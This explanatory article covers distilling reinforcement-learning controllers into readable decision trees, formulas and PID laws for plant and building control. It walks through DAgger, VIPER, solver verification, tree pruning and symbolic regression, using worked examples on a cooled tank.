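# Distilling reinforcement-learning policies into readable surrogate controllers

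## Neural plant controllers and their readable surrogates

A controller in a chemical plant, a power station or a large building takes in measurements such as temperatures and flows, and sets valves, pumps and heaters in response. Engineers have traditionally written such controllers as short formulas. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the results and gradually improves its choices. The resulting controller is often a neural network with thousands of numerical weights, which tell an engineer almost nothing about what a valve will do next. One response to this problem is distillation, which fits a simpler controller, such as a decision tree or a formula, to the actions that the network chooses. The network is called the *teacher network*, and the simpler controller is its *surrogate*.

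### What a learned controller computes

The *state* is what the controller measures, and the *action* is what it does. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a process whose state is a temperature and a concentration, and whose actions set the coolant flow or the reactant feed. The same action can have different effects. In the example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature by one step with 90 percent probability, and a disturbance leaves it unchanged the other 10 percent of the time. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. After every action the controller receives a *reward*, a number that rates the immediate result. Process engineers often use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The *return* is the total reward over a run, often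 with later rewards discounted.

An invented example, a cooled tank, makes this more concrete. Let *e* be the temperature of the tank above its setpoint, the target value, in kelvin. Every minute a neural network takes *e* as its input and opens the coolant valve to

50 + 40·tanh(*e*/5) percent.

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the valve always stays between 10 and 90 percent. It is at 50 percent when the tank is at its setpoint, 65 percent when the tank is 2 K too hot and 89 percent when it is 10 K too hot. A real network would encode this curve in its weights, without a readable formula. The reward for each minute could be −*e*², which penalizes large errors much more than small ones.

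Two further quantities describe how good a situation is. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the value V(s) as the expected return from state s when the controller follows the policy, and Q(s,a) as the expected return when the controller first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. Comparing Q across actions shows how much the choice matters. When the tank is 0.2 K above its setpoint, valve settings of 45 and 55 percent lead to nearly the same return. When the tank is 10 K too hot and the reaction inside is close to running away, the two settings may lead to very different returns. The second case is a *critical state*, one in which a wrong action loses much of the later reward. VIPER, a method for fitting trees, gives critical states more weight.

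### PID loops, model predictive control and operators

A learned controller is added to a plant that already has controllers, and those at the lowest level are PID controllers. A PID controller adds up three terms, one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time and one to the error's rate of change. Tuning it means choosing a gain for each term. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of regulatory controllers had a PID structure. The reasons for this result still apply. Most chemical processes run close to a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains, and PID is easy to implement.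 It does less well on strongly nonlinear processes with no steady state in the operating range. Hein and colleagues add that PID control responds symmetrically on both sides of the setpoint and does no planning.

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of future actions, applies the first one and then starts again. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) compares MPC with reinforcement learning. MPC needs a full model and a lot of computation while the plant runs, but it handles constraints straightforwardly. Reinforcement learning moves nearly all of the computation to the training phase and can work with or without a model, but its handling of constraints is still immature.

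Control engineers take stability guarantees and tracking that ends exactly on the setpoint for granted, but Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning does not in itself provide either. Suppose that in warm weather the cooled tank needs its valve 60 percent open just to hold its temperature. The network opens the valve that far only when *e* is about 1.3 K, so the tank settles about 1.3 K above the setpoint. A PID controller would keep accumulating the error and opening the valve until the error was gone.

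Reinforcement learning can enter this hierarchy at several points. It can tune the gains of PID loops, choose setpoints for the loops below it or move the valves itself. Lawrence and colleagues found few implementations on physical systems by early 2024, and most of those involved PID tuning or small problems such as laboratory tanks. But reinforcement learning has also controlled full-size plants directly. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2023) announced that the chemical maker ENEOS Materials would formally adopt Yokogawa's learning algorithm FKDPP, which had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), AI functions became a standard part of CENTUM, the company's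 plant control system, in the version on sale since 19 November 2026. These plants show that learned controllers run in industry, but they are weaker evidence about neural controllers because FKDPP builds its policy from kernel functions rather than a deep neural network.

Operators remain responsible for all of this. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), operators using the new CENTUM version follow the AI control block from their usual workstation, much like a PID loop. But with a PID loop, they can look up three gains and work out roughly what it will do. At ENEOS, engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then checked its control actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Such a check covers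 only the situations somebody thought to try. A readable surrogate is appealing because an engineer could inspect the rule itself.

### What a surrogate looks like on paper

The forms differ a good deal in what an engineer would actually have in hand. For the cooled tank, they could look like this:

| Form | On paper | Valve at 2 K | Valve at 10 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | A long list of weights | 65% | 89% |
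| Axis-aligned tree | *e* below −3: 17%; −3 to 0: 39%; 0 to 3: 61%; above 3: 83% | 61% | 83% |
| Formula | 50 + 8*e* − 0.107*e*³ | 65% | 23% |
| Linear law | 50 + 8*e* | 66% | 100% (fully open) |
| PID controller | 50 + 8*e* + 0.5·(sum of past *e*) + 2·(latest change in *e*) | Depends on the past | Depends on the past |

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests with an action at the end of each path. In an *axis-aligned* tree, each test compares one measurement with a threshold. This kind of tree is easy to follow, but its output changes in steps. In the table, the valve jumps by 22 percentage points whenever the temperature crosses the setpoint.

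An *oblique* tree tests a weighted sum of several measurements instead. The tank has only one measurement, so suppose the controller also receives *r*, the rate of warming in kelvin per minute. The test "*e* + 2*r* > 3" then treats a tank that is 1 K too hot and warming by 2 K a minute like a steady tank that is 5 K too hot. An axis-aligned tree needs a staircase of tests to approximate that diagonal boundary. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, avoided this when they distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart. They gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single axis-aligned test could represent the diagonal boundary.

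A formula calculates the action from the measurements, and the simplest kind is a linear law, which is a weighted sum. When a controller chooses among a few discrete actions, a linear law can score each action and pick the highest. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes a policy of this kind, made up of three short weighted sums and a comparison, for a standard test problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. A PID controller is also a weighted sum, but it includes the history of the error, which the tank's network does not have as an input. Its practical advantage is that plants already have the software to run it and staff who know how to tune it.

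Researchers also combine trees with equations. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) fits trees that divide the state space into regions and use a separate formula in each. The teacher is a model predictive controller for a reactor rather than a neural network, but the fitting problem is much the same. Trees are the most common form of surrogate policy, used in 17 of the 34 works in Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024. Only two of the 34 use equations.

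Which form is easiest to read depends on what the reader has to do. Kohler and colleagues distinguish two senses of *simulatability*, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a controller will do. They separate the effort of computing a single action from the effort of reading the entire policy. A decision tree with a thousand leaves may need only ten comparisons to compute an action but still be too long to read through.

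### How engineers fit the copy

The simplest procedure is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers let the teacher network run the plant or a simulator, record each state together with the action the network took, and fit the surrogate to these pairs like any other statistical model. The weakness of this method is that the record contains only the states that the teacher network visits.

A surrogate can match the network on recorded data and still fail in use, as the cubic formula in the table shows. Suppose the network kept the tank within 3 K of its setpoint throughout the recording. In that range the formula stays within half a percentage point of the network. If a batch of hot feed then pushes the tank to 6 K above the setpoint, the network would open the valve to 83 percent, but the formula opens it only to 75. Above about 5 K, the formula closes the valve as the tank gets hotter, to 59 percent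 at 8 K and 23 percent at 10 K. The reduced cooling lets the tank heat up more, which takes it further from the recorded states and makes the formula's error larger. This can happen because the controller works in a *closed loop*, in which its actions change what it measures next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result. If a copy disagrees with its teacher with probability ε on the states that the teacher visits, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1, then over T steps the copy's total loss can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T. For a run of 1,000 steps and one disagreement in 1,000 states, T²ε is 1,000, which equals the loss from failing at every step.

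Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher network, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states that it reaches.
3. Compute what the teacher network would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and fit the surrogate again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the surrogate that performs best in validation runs.

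In the tank, the first faulty surrogate lets the temperature error climb to 10 K, and step 3 supplies the missing valve opening for that state, 89 percent. Once the data cover the range from −10 to 10 K evenly, the best-fitting cubic is roughly 50 + 6.9*e* − 0.034*e*³, which opens the valve to 85 percent at 10 K. However, the new formula is almost 2 percentage points off at 2 K, where the old one was nearly exact. A short formula has limited flexibility, so making it more accurate in rare states makes it less accurate in common ones.

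With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that the chosen family of surrogates can reach on the states seen during fitting, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the improvement over behaviour cloning is large. But u may be about as large as T when one wrong action can start a runaway reaction, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning. The proof also assumes a smooth, strongly curved loss function, an assumption that the usual step-by-step method of growing trees does not satisfy, so for trees the case for DAgger rests on experiments. The results are encouraging. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced surrogates with higher returns than behaviour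 cloning did, both on classic control problems and on simulated robots.

Step 2 is awkward in a real plant because it means letting an unfinished surrogate control equipment such as a distillation column. The runs therefore have to take place in a simulator, and they reach the right states only if the simulator resembles the plant. As a simpler alternative, Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher network's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. This adds states near the teacher's usual path, but not necessarily the ones that the surrogate's own mistakes lead to.

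### Running the plant or explaining the network

An engineer can use a finished surrogate in two ways. The first is to let it run the plant in place of the network, which can then be switched off. Al-Tamari and Kadour tested their tree this way, by letting it balance the pole on its own. The second is to keep the network running the plant and use the surrogate to explain what the network does. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, fitting a tree to an agent with DAgger and drawing explanations of the agent's behaviour from the tree while the original policy continues to act.

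The importance of a disagreement between the network and its surrogate depends on which one runs the plant. At 0.5 K above the setpoint, the tank's network opens the valve to 54 percent, while the four-part tree in the table gives 61. If the tree runs the plant, this difference matters only if it keeps the tank from holding its temperature. If the network runs the plant, an operator who relies on the tree is misinformed about the valve position. A surrogate that runs the plant has to be right in the states its own actions lead to, which is what DAgger is for. One that explains the network has to be right wherever the network's actions lead, including during upsets too rare to appear in an ordinary recording.

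People who work on these methods disagree about whether and how to use them. Some would replace the network with a tree, and others with a formula, a linear law or a PID loop. A third group would keep the network in control and use the surrogate only to explain it. A fourth would skip the surrogate and train a readable controller directly on the reward. They differ on how much control performance a surrogate loses, whether close agreement with the network (*fidelity*) means that the plant will behave the same way, and whether operators understand and rightly trust a surrogate that differs from the running controller.

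## The case for replacing the network with a decision tree

Supporters of replacement would let the tree run the plant and switch the network off. Engineers can read a tree, check it with a solver, repair it by hand and run it on ordinary control hardware. If it also controls the plant about as well as the network does, they need the network only to train the tree.

The network is still needed at the start because trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, compared trees trained with and without a network on cart-pole, a test problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. A method that kept retraining a tree from experience reached a return of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while a tree fitted to a trained network reached the full 200. They argue, following earlier work, that networks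 do better mainly because they are easier to train. A simpler model can often represent the same behaviour once a network has found it.

The hardware argument has some practical support. In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025) extracted three trees to run the air-handling unit of a simulated building. The trees used only 3 percent more electricity than the network, and such rules fit into buildings' existing control systems. *Iterative Decision Tree Learning in the Real World* (FH Köln, 2024) reports that, on a physical rig, a tree swung up and balanced a pendulum on a cart as well as the network it was distilled from.

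### How VIPER builds a tree

The best-known method for extracting trees is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It is a version of DAgger that concentrates on the states where mistakes are expensive. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher network several times and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Give every recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s,a). This is the return if the network carries on as usual, minus the return if the controller takes the worst available action once and the network then takes over again.
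3. Draw a new dataset at random from the recorded one, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm.
5. Run this tree and, as in DAgger, add the states that it reaches to the earlier data, together with the network's actions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then test all the trees and keep the one that performs best.

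CART grows a tree from the top. It tries every measurement and every useful threshold, and picks the test that best separates the actions. A common measure of separation is the Gini score, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action in a group. It is 0 when every state in the group has the same action and 0.5 when the group is split evenly between two actions. CART then splits each group the same way, and so on.

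The weight in step 2 is large in critical states. Suppose the controller of the cooled tank can open its valve to 10, 50 or 90 percent. At 0.2 K above the setpoint, the expected return might be −20 with the network's choice and −21 with the worst choice, which gives a weight of 1. At 10 K above the setpoint, close to a runaway reaction, the two returns might be −300 and −800, which gives a weight of 500. VIPER would draw the hot state 500 times as often as the mild one, and CART would choose tests that separate hot states correctly. DAgger weights both states equally, so its tree can use many nodes to reproduce choices that hardly affect the plant.

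VIPER requires Q, which some teachers do not provide. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust action probabilities directly and do not have to learn the value of each action. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the network's probability for each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's scores for its two most likely actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers one action, which does not necessarily reflect how much worse the plant would perform under another.

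### What the weighting guarantees

VIPER's weight comes from an exact result about returns. For any surrogate, the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states it visits in a run, where a is the action it chooses, equals the return it loses compared with its teacher. Each term is the expected return lost when the surrogate acts once before the teacher takes over again. The weight is the largest value this term can have in a given state, because it assumes the worst action.

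Bastani and colleagues use this to improve on DAgger's bound of uTε, where u is the harm from the worst single mistake. With weighted data, the bound is Tε′ plus a small term, where ε′ is the average of the weight times the disagreement. This bound still depends on u indirectly, because a disagreement in a critical state makes ε′ large.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, each worth one point, and one wrong action can lose all 1,000 points. If the tree disagrees with the network in 1 percent of states, DAgger's bound is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, ten times the points available. If all the disagreements are in states where the worst action loses half a point, ε′ is 0.005 and the new bound is only 5. The new bound also reaches 10,000 if the worst action in those states loses 1,000 points. A tree can therefore have a good guarantee despite many disagreements, provided they are harmless. Bastani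 and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that agrees with the teacher more often gets less reward.

Like DAgger's guarantee, this one does not strictly cover trees, so the evidence that VIPER works is also experimental.

### Smaller trees with the same score

The main experiment uses the Atari game Pong, in which the best possible score is 21. The teacher is a network that plays from screen images and always scores 21. The tree instead receives seven numbers that describe the ball and the player's paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to match it. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as for 21, and DAgger needed 3,459.

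On cart-pole, a three-node tree with one test and two actions achieved a perfect return. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints accept continuous commands, was much harder. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, about 4 percent below the network's 4,189.

It is less clear how much of the saving in nodes comes from the weights. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the standard version of Atari Pong and found that trees of equal size played about equally well with and without them. Unlike in the earlier comparison, their trees could test differences between two measurements and were limited by number of leaves rather than depth, and their teacher may not have supplied good estimates of Q. Because the tenfold reduction is a result for one version of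 Pong, a plant engineer should not count on a similar reduction.

### A counterexample, two repairs and a proof

Bastani and colleagues were more interested in verification than in readability, and they demonstrated verification on their own simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces around a frictionless box while the controller moves a paddle along the bottom edge. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. The network kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games, and VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that also played perfectly.

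The researchers then asked whether the tree could ever lose. Test games cannot settle this because the ball can start from infinitely many positions. However, the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree takes the same action throughout each of its regions, so every step of the game follows one of a limited number of linear formulas. One can therefore use equations and inequalities to state that a ball starting in the upper half of the box will be back there within 40 steps. If this is true, the tree never loses, because the same argument applies each time the ball returns.

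They gave the negation of this claim to Z3, a solver that looks for numbers satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Any solution would describe a game that the tree loses, so if none exists, the claim is true.

Z3 found a game that the controller lost. When the ball started near the side of the box, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers inspected the tree, found a region where it took a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top that chose a safer action there. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem, without any change to the tree. After each repair they ran Z3 again, and it proved that the controller never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

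The network did not fail in the game that Z3 found, so this flaw seems to have come from the copying. But the researchers could not tell whether the network would lose some other game. The main argument for replacement is that, although the tree had a fault that the network lacked, the researchers could find the fault, fix it and prove that no other remained.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" measured how far the seven numbers describing a state in Atari Pong could shift before the controller changed its action. The calculation took less than three seconds for each of five states with a 769-node tree. With a neural network, Reluplex, a leading verification tool at the time, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so a smaller tree is faster to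 check as well as easier to read.

A proof about a controller's effects also needs a model of the plant. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari tree never loses because they had no equations for that game. They had equations for cart-pole, but their proof that the pole stays up uses a linear approximation of them and covers only the first ten steps, and a similar proof for a chemical reactor would be harder.

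Copying also does not add properties that the teacher lacks. The researchers tried to show that the cart-pole tree was stable, meaning the pole eventually comes to rest upright. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, since the network had been rewarded only for keeping the pole from falling. To get a stable tree, they had to replace the teacher with a classical controller calculated from a model of the cart. The new tree had three nodes, and a solver confirmed in about four seconds that it was stable in a small region around the upright position, again using approximate equations.

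### Heating a building with a corrected tree

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) applies the same approach to heating and cooling. The teacher is a planner that uses a neural network trained on the building's records to predict the next indoor temperature. Every 15 minutes, the planner tests 1,000 random 20-step sequences of thermostat settings on the network and applies the first setting of the best sequence.

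The planner is inconsistent because its sequences are random. An and colleagues ran it ten times through the same simulated day with the same weather. At one time of day, it had a more than 10 percent chance of setting the heating to 15 °C and a more than 10 percent chance of setting it to 22 °C. To give the tree a single answer to learn for each state, they ran the planner many times on each state and recorded only the most frequent setting (the mode).

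An and colleagues also had to choose which states to include. They drew them from the building's past data and added a little random noise, so that the tree would also learn about similar states missing from the records. The tree's inputs are the indoor temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people in the room. Dividing the five continuous inputs into 20 intervals each would give 3.2 million combinations, most of which never occur in a given city. Planning once for each combination would take 444 hours at half a second per run. Using past data saves a great deal of computation, but leaves the tree with few examples of unusual weather.

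CART then fitted the tree, and the researchers checked it against three criteria:

- If the room is too warm, the setting must be below the current temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setting must be above the current temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.

A program can check the first two criteria exactly. The tests on the path to a leaf define a box of states, such as all those with an indoor temperature below 19 °C and an outdoor temperature above 5 °C. The program finds the leaves whose boxes lie outside the comfort range, compares each leaf's setting with the temperature, and replaces any wrong setting with the middle of the range. However, the published procedure checks only boxes that lie entirely outside the range. If the range starts at 20 °C, a leaf that covers both 19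 and 21 °C would go unchecked unless the program first split it in two.

The third criterion depends on future weather, so An and colleagues estimated the probability from random samples. They used the learned temperature model to predict the next state for each sample, so the estimate is only as good as that model.

They tested the trees in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, on a five-zone building of 463 m². The simulation covered one January in each of two cities. The savings in the table are relative to the building's default rule-based controller. CLUE is an earlier planning method that An and colleagues treat as the state of the art.

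| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves corrected | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Energy saved by the tree in a month | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Energy saved by CLUE in a month | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

All 88 faulty leaves in Tucson, about 5 percent of the tree's leaves, failed to call for heat when the room was too cold. Nobody would have found them by looking at average energy use.

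An and colleagues report that the tree saved 68.4 percent more energy than CLUE. This is the average of the increases in the two cities, which were 15 and 121 percent. Combining the two cities' savings before comparing them gives an increase of 37 percent. These percentages measure the increase in savings, and the building's total consumption fell by a smaller fraction.

### How a copy can outperform its teacher

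A surrogate achieves a higher return than its teacher if, on balance, it chooses better actions where the two differ. Better actions contribute negative terms to the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a). Such an improvement is unlikely when the teacher is close to optimal, but many teachers are not.

In the building study, the tree probably outperformed the planner because it was trained on the most frequent setting from many planning runs. A single run often picks a poor setting because of unlucky random sequences, and taking the mode of many runs removes most of this noise. An and colleagues did not test a planner that takes the mode of many runs while it operates, which might have done as well as the tree. Such a planner would easily fit into a 15-minute interval, since preparing one example for the tree took an average of 16.8 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The tree itself adds speed,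 needing only 0.2 milliseconds per decision, which makes it suitable for the modest computers found in most buildings.

A tree can also outperform the network it was copied from, because engineers can keep training it. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) first fitted trees to a network's actions and then adjusted the numbers in the tests to increase the return. In one of their problems, a simulated arm with five links and one motor has to lift its tip to a given height. The network succeeded in 89 percent of runs and switched erratically between torques. The retrained tree switched much less and, after the researchers had removed its unused branches, succeeded in 99 percent of runs with a single test on two of the ten measurements. Because the second stage trains on the reward, this result supports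 using a network to find a tree's structure more than it supports pure copying.

### Trees for valves and motors

Most valves and motors accept any value in a range, but a tree with one fixed action per leaf, such as the four-part tree for the cooled tank, can only move them in steps.

Al-Tamari and Kadour studied what these steps do to a controller. Their teacher network balances a pole by applying any force between −3 and 3 units. Their tree has at most seven levels of tests, so it can output at most 128 different forces. The extra input, which combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, made it possible to keep the tree this small. In 50 test runs, the tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps every time, and its return equalled the network's.

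The network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, but the tree kept switching the direction of the force, and the pole swung between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such chattering could wear out real machinery. They also argue that the swing stays within safe limits, but their figures conflict, because they put the swing at about 0.5 radians on each side and a run ends in failure at 0.209. Fifty successful runs are good evidence that the tree works in this simulator, but they do not prove that it is stable.

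Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, which would also delay its reactions. Another solution is to put a linear formula in each leaf. For the cooled tank, a tree could open the valve to 13 percent when *e* is below −5.5 K, to 50 + 6.5*e* percent between −5.5 and 5.5 K, and to 87 percent above that. These three leaves stay within 5 percentage points of the network everywhere, while the earlier tree with four fixed settings is off by more than 11 in places. The valve also no longer jumps at the setpoint, where the tank is most of the time.

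The stable cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues had leaves of this kind. *ORCAID* (2026) combines such leaves with oblique tests. Its trees reached high returns with few parameters on tasks with up to 17 inputs and 6 continuous actions. The paper reports that such trees can match or outperform the original network, and suggests deploying them instead.

### When the tree is too large to read

The most serious objection is that many extracted trees are too large to read in practice. Kohler and colleagues make this point about VIPER's trees, which are easy to trace for one action but too long to read in full. The trees in the building study had more than a thousand nodes. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

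A tree's size matters a great deal if engineers are supposed to notice and correct bad rules, but less if the purpose is verification, since a solver can handle thousands of leaves. Supporters of trees reply, with good evidence, that much of the size is unnecessary. In the building study, control performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, but the trees kept growing as the researchers added more. A tree fitted to 100 examples can have at most 100 leaves, or 199 nodes. The published trees, with 1,199 and 3,291 nodes, were therefore much larger than good control required.

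Changing how the fitting procedure measures error can produce smaller trees. VIPER gives critical states a high weight, but treats all wrong actions in a state alike. In the tank at 10 K, the network opens the valve to 90 percent. Opening it to 50 percent might lose 100 points of return, and opening it to 10 percent might lose 500, but VIPER gives both errors a weight of 500. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, instead penalize each action by the expected return it loses, V(s) − Q(s,a). When a leaf has to cover states that need different actions, it can then use the action that loses the least return overall.

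On its own, this criterion works well only for large trees. A small tree makes so many harmless changes to the teacher's behaviour that it ends up in states missing from the data. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty for every disagreement. They compared their methods with behaviour cloning and two other baselines on three classic control problems, at six tree sizes from 1 to 63 nodes. One of their variants had the highest return in 15 of the 18 cases. On cart-pole with at most seven nodes, their best variant had a return of 194 out of 200, compared with 168 for behaviour cloning and 181 for a form of VIPER that used the same recorded data. The comparison somewhat favours their methods, because they entered four variants and chose the penalty size by looking at the returns.

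They also tested the criterion on the seven-number version of Pong with trees of at most 80 nodes. It scored 21, and standard VIPER did about as well, so VIPER's original 769 nodes were probably more than the game needs. The new method used only games played by the teacher, and its tree visited states much closer to the teacher's than the VIPER tree did. In a plant, using only the teacher's data would avoid running unfinished trees, although Pong is weak evidence that skipping that step would be safe.

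Researchers can also shrink a tree after fitting it. Dhebar and colleagues extracted a tree with 26 rules for landing a simulated spacecraft and kept only the top four, which landed it in 51 percent of runs. Retraining the numbers in those four rules on the reward raised the figure to 96 percent, compared with 94 percent for the network, although the network still had a slightly higher return. But each rule is a nonlinear formula with several terms, so the four rules take longer to understand than four simple thresholds. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and records the return after each cut, so engineers can choose their own balance between size and return. For heat pumps, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) adds tests only where they help,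 and its larger trees came closer to the teacher than evenly grown trees with the same number of tests.

Trees can be smaller still if several actions are acceptable in the same state. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) starts from provably correct controllers constructed by other software. These controllers may allow more than one safe action in a state, and the method chooses one while building the tree. On 5 of 10 case studies, the resulting trees had fewer than ten tests. VIPER and DAgger train the tree to reproduce one particular action even where another would do equally well, which wastes nodes.

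Kohler and colleagues designed their method, INTERPRETER, for readability. It limits the number of leaves, and each test compares either one measurement or the difference between two with a threshold. It then prints the tree as a short program. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the network on the half-cheetah, the robot for which VIPER had needed 9,757 nodes, though the two studies used different teachers.

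The researchers then edited these programs by hand. In the game Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the score rewards only shooting enemies. The network had learned to ignore rescues, and the program copied from it ignored them too. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine to the surface whenever it has a diver on board. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 19 to 98.5 percent. In Pong, they noticed that the program was following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, since the two usually move together, and so it played badly when the opponent stood still. Replacing one variable name fixed this without retraining. A building controller could have a similar fault, for example relying on the time of day because it usually matches the number of people present.

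None of these small programs could control the simulated walking robots Walker2d and Hopper, and none matched the network at Atari Tennis, even with 64 nodes. Fitting a separate 32-node program for each side of the net improved the Tennis result. CART may be part of the problem, because it chooses one test at a time without looking ahead. Some tasks may also need more rules than a person can read. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) concludes that its simplified trees cannot replace the networks, which earned higher rewards and also took forecasts of demand and price into account. It still recommends the tree over the building's existing controller for an owner who wants a simple and transparent system, because the tree outperformed that controller.

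## The case for replacing the network with a formula, a linear law or a PID loop

Supporters of formulas also want to replace the network, but they think a decision tree works poorly where a valve or motor has to move smoothly. The tree that Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled kept reversing its force on the cart, whereas the output of a simple formula changes gradually with the measurements. Control engineers also have long experience with equations, and they know how to calculate how a loop will respond, adjust its constants and maintain it for years.

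This experience is greatest with PID loops. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), engineers generally set them up without a model of the process and tune them with well-established rules, either by hand or with software from the major suppliers. Skogestad (2026) argues in *PID is the future of Advanced Control* that control built around PID loops will often be preferable to model predictive control (MPC), which costs a lot to implement and maintain. A neural controller also needs specialist maintenance, so the argument largely applies to it too. Hägglund (2026) recalls in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control* that researchers working on an automatic PID tuner were often wrong because they wanted something advanced when users wanted something simple.

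### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data, choosing both its structure and its constants. For a surrogate, the data are states paired with the network's actions. The search scores each formula on its error and its length, since otherwise it could keep adding terms to fit the data slightly better. Length is usually the number of symbols, so 50 + 8*e* has a length of five: the plus sign, the implied multiplication sign, two constants and *e*.

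PySR is a widely used program for this search. *SymTorch* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Start with several separate populations of formulas.
2. Pick a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compare their accuracy and length. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy at random, by altering, adding or removing a symbol or by swapping a part with another formula.
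4. After a set number of these contests, simplify the formulas and adjust their constants to reduce the error.
5. Record the best formula found at each length, and repeat from step 2.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) explains that PySR simplifies formulas only occasionally because the search can reach some good formulas only through clumsy intermediate ones. PySR also adjusts the penalty for each formula length during the search to keep short and long formulas about equally common.

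The result is a list from which an engineer can choose. Suppose the data for the cooled tank cover temperature errors from −10 to 10 K evenly. The list might then include these formulas:

| Formula | Symbols | Typical (root-mean-square) error in valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 28.8 points |
| 50 + 4.9*e* | 5 | 5.3 points |
| 50 + 40·tanh(*e*/5) | 8 | 0 |
| 50 + *e*·(6.9 − 0.034·*e*·*e*) | 11 | 1.2 points |

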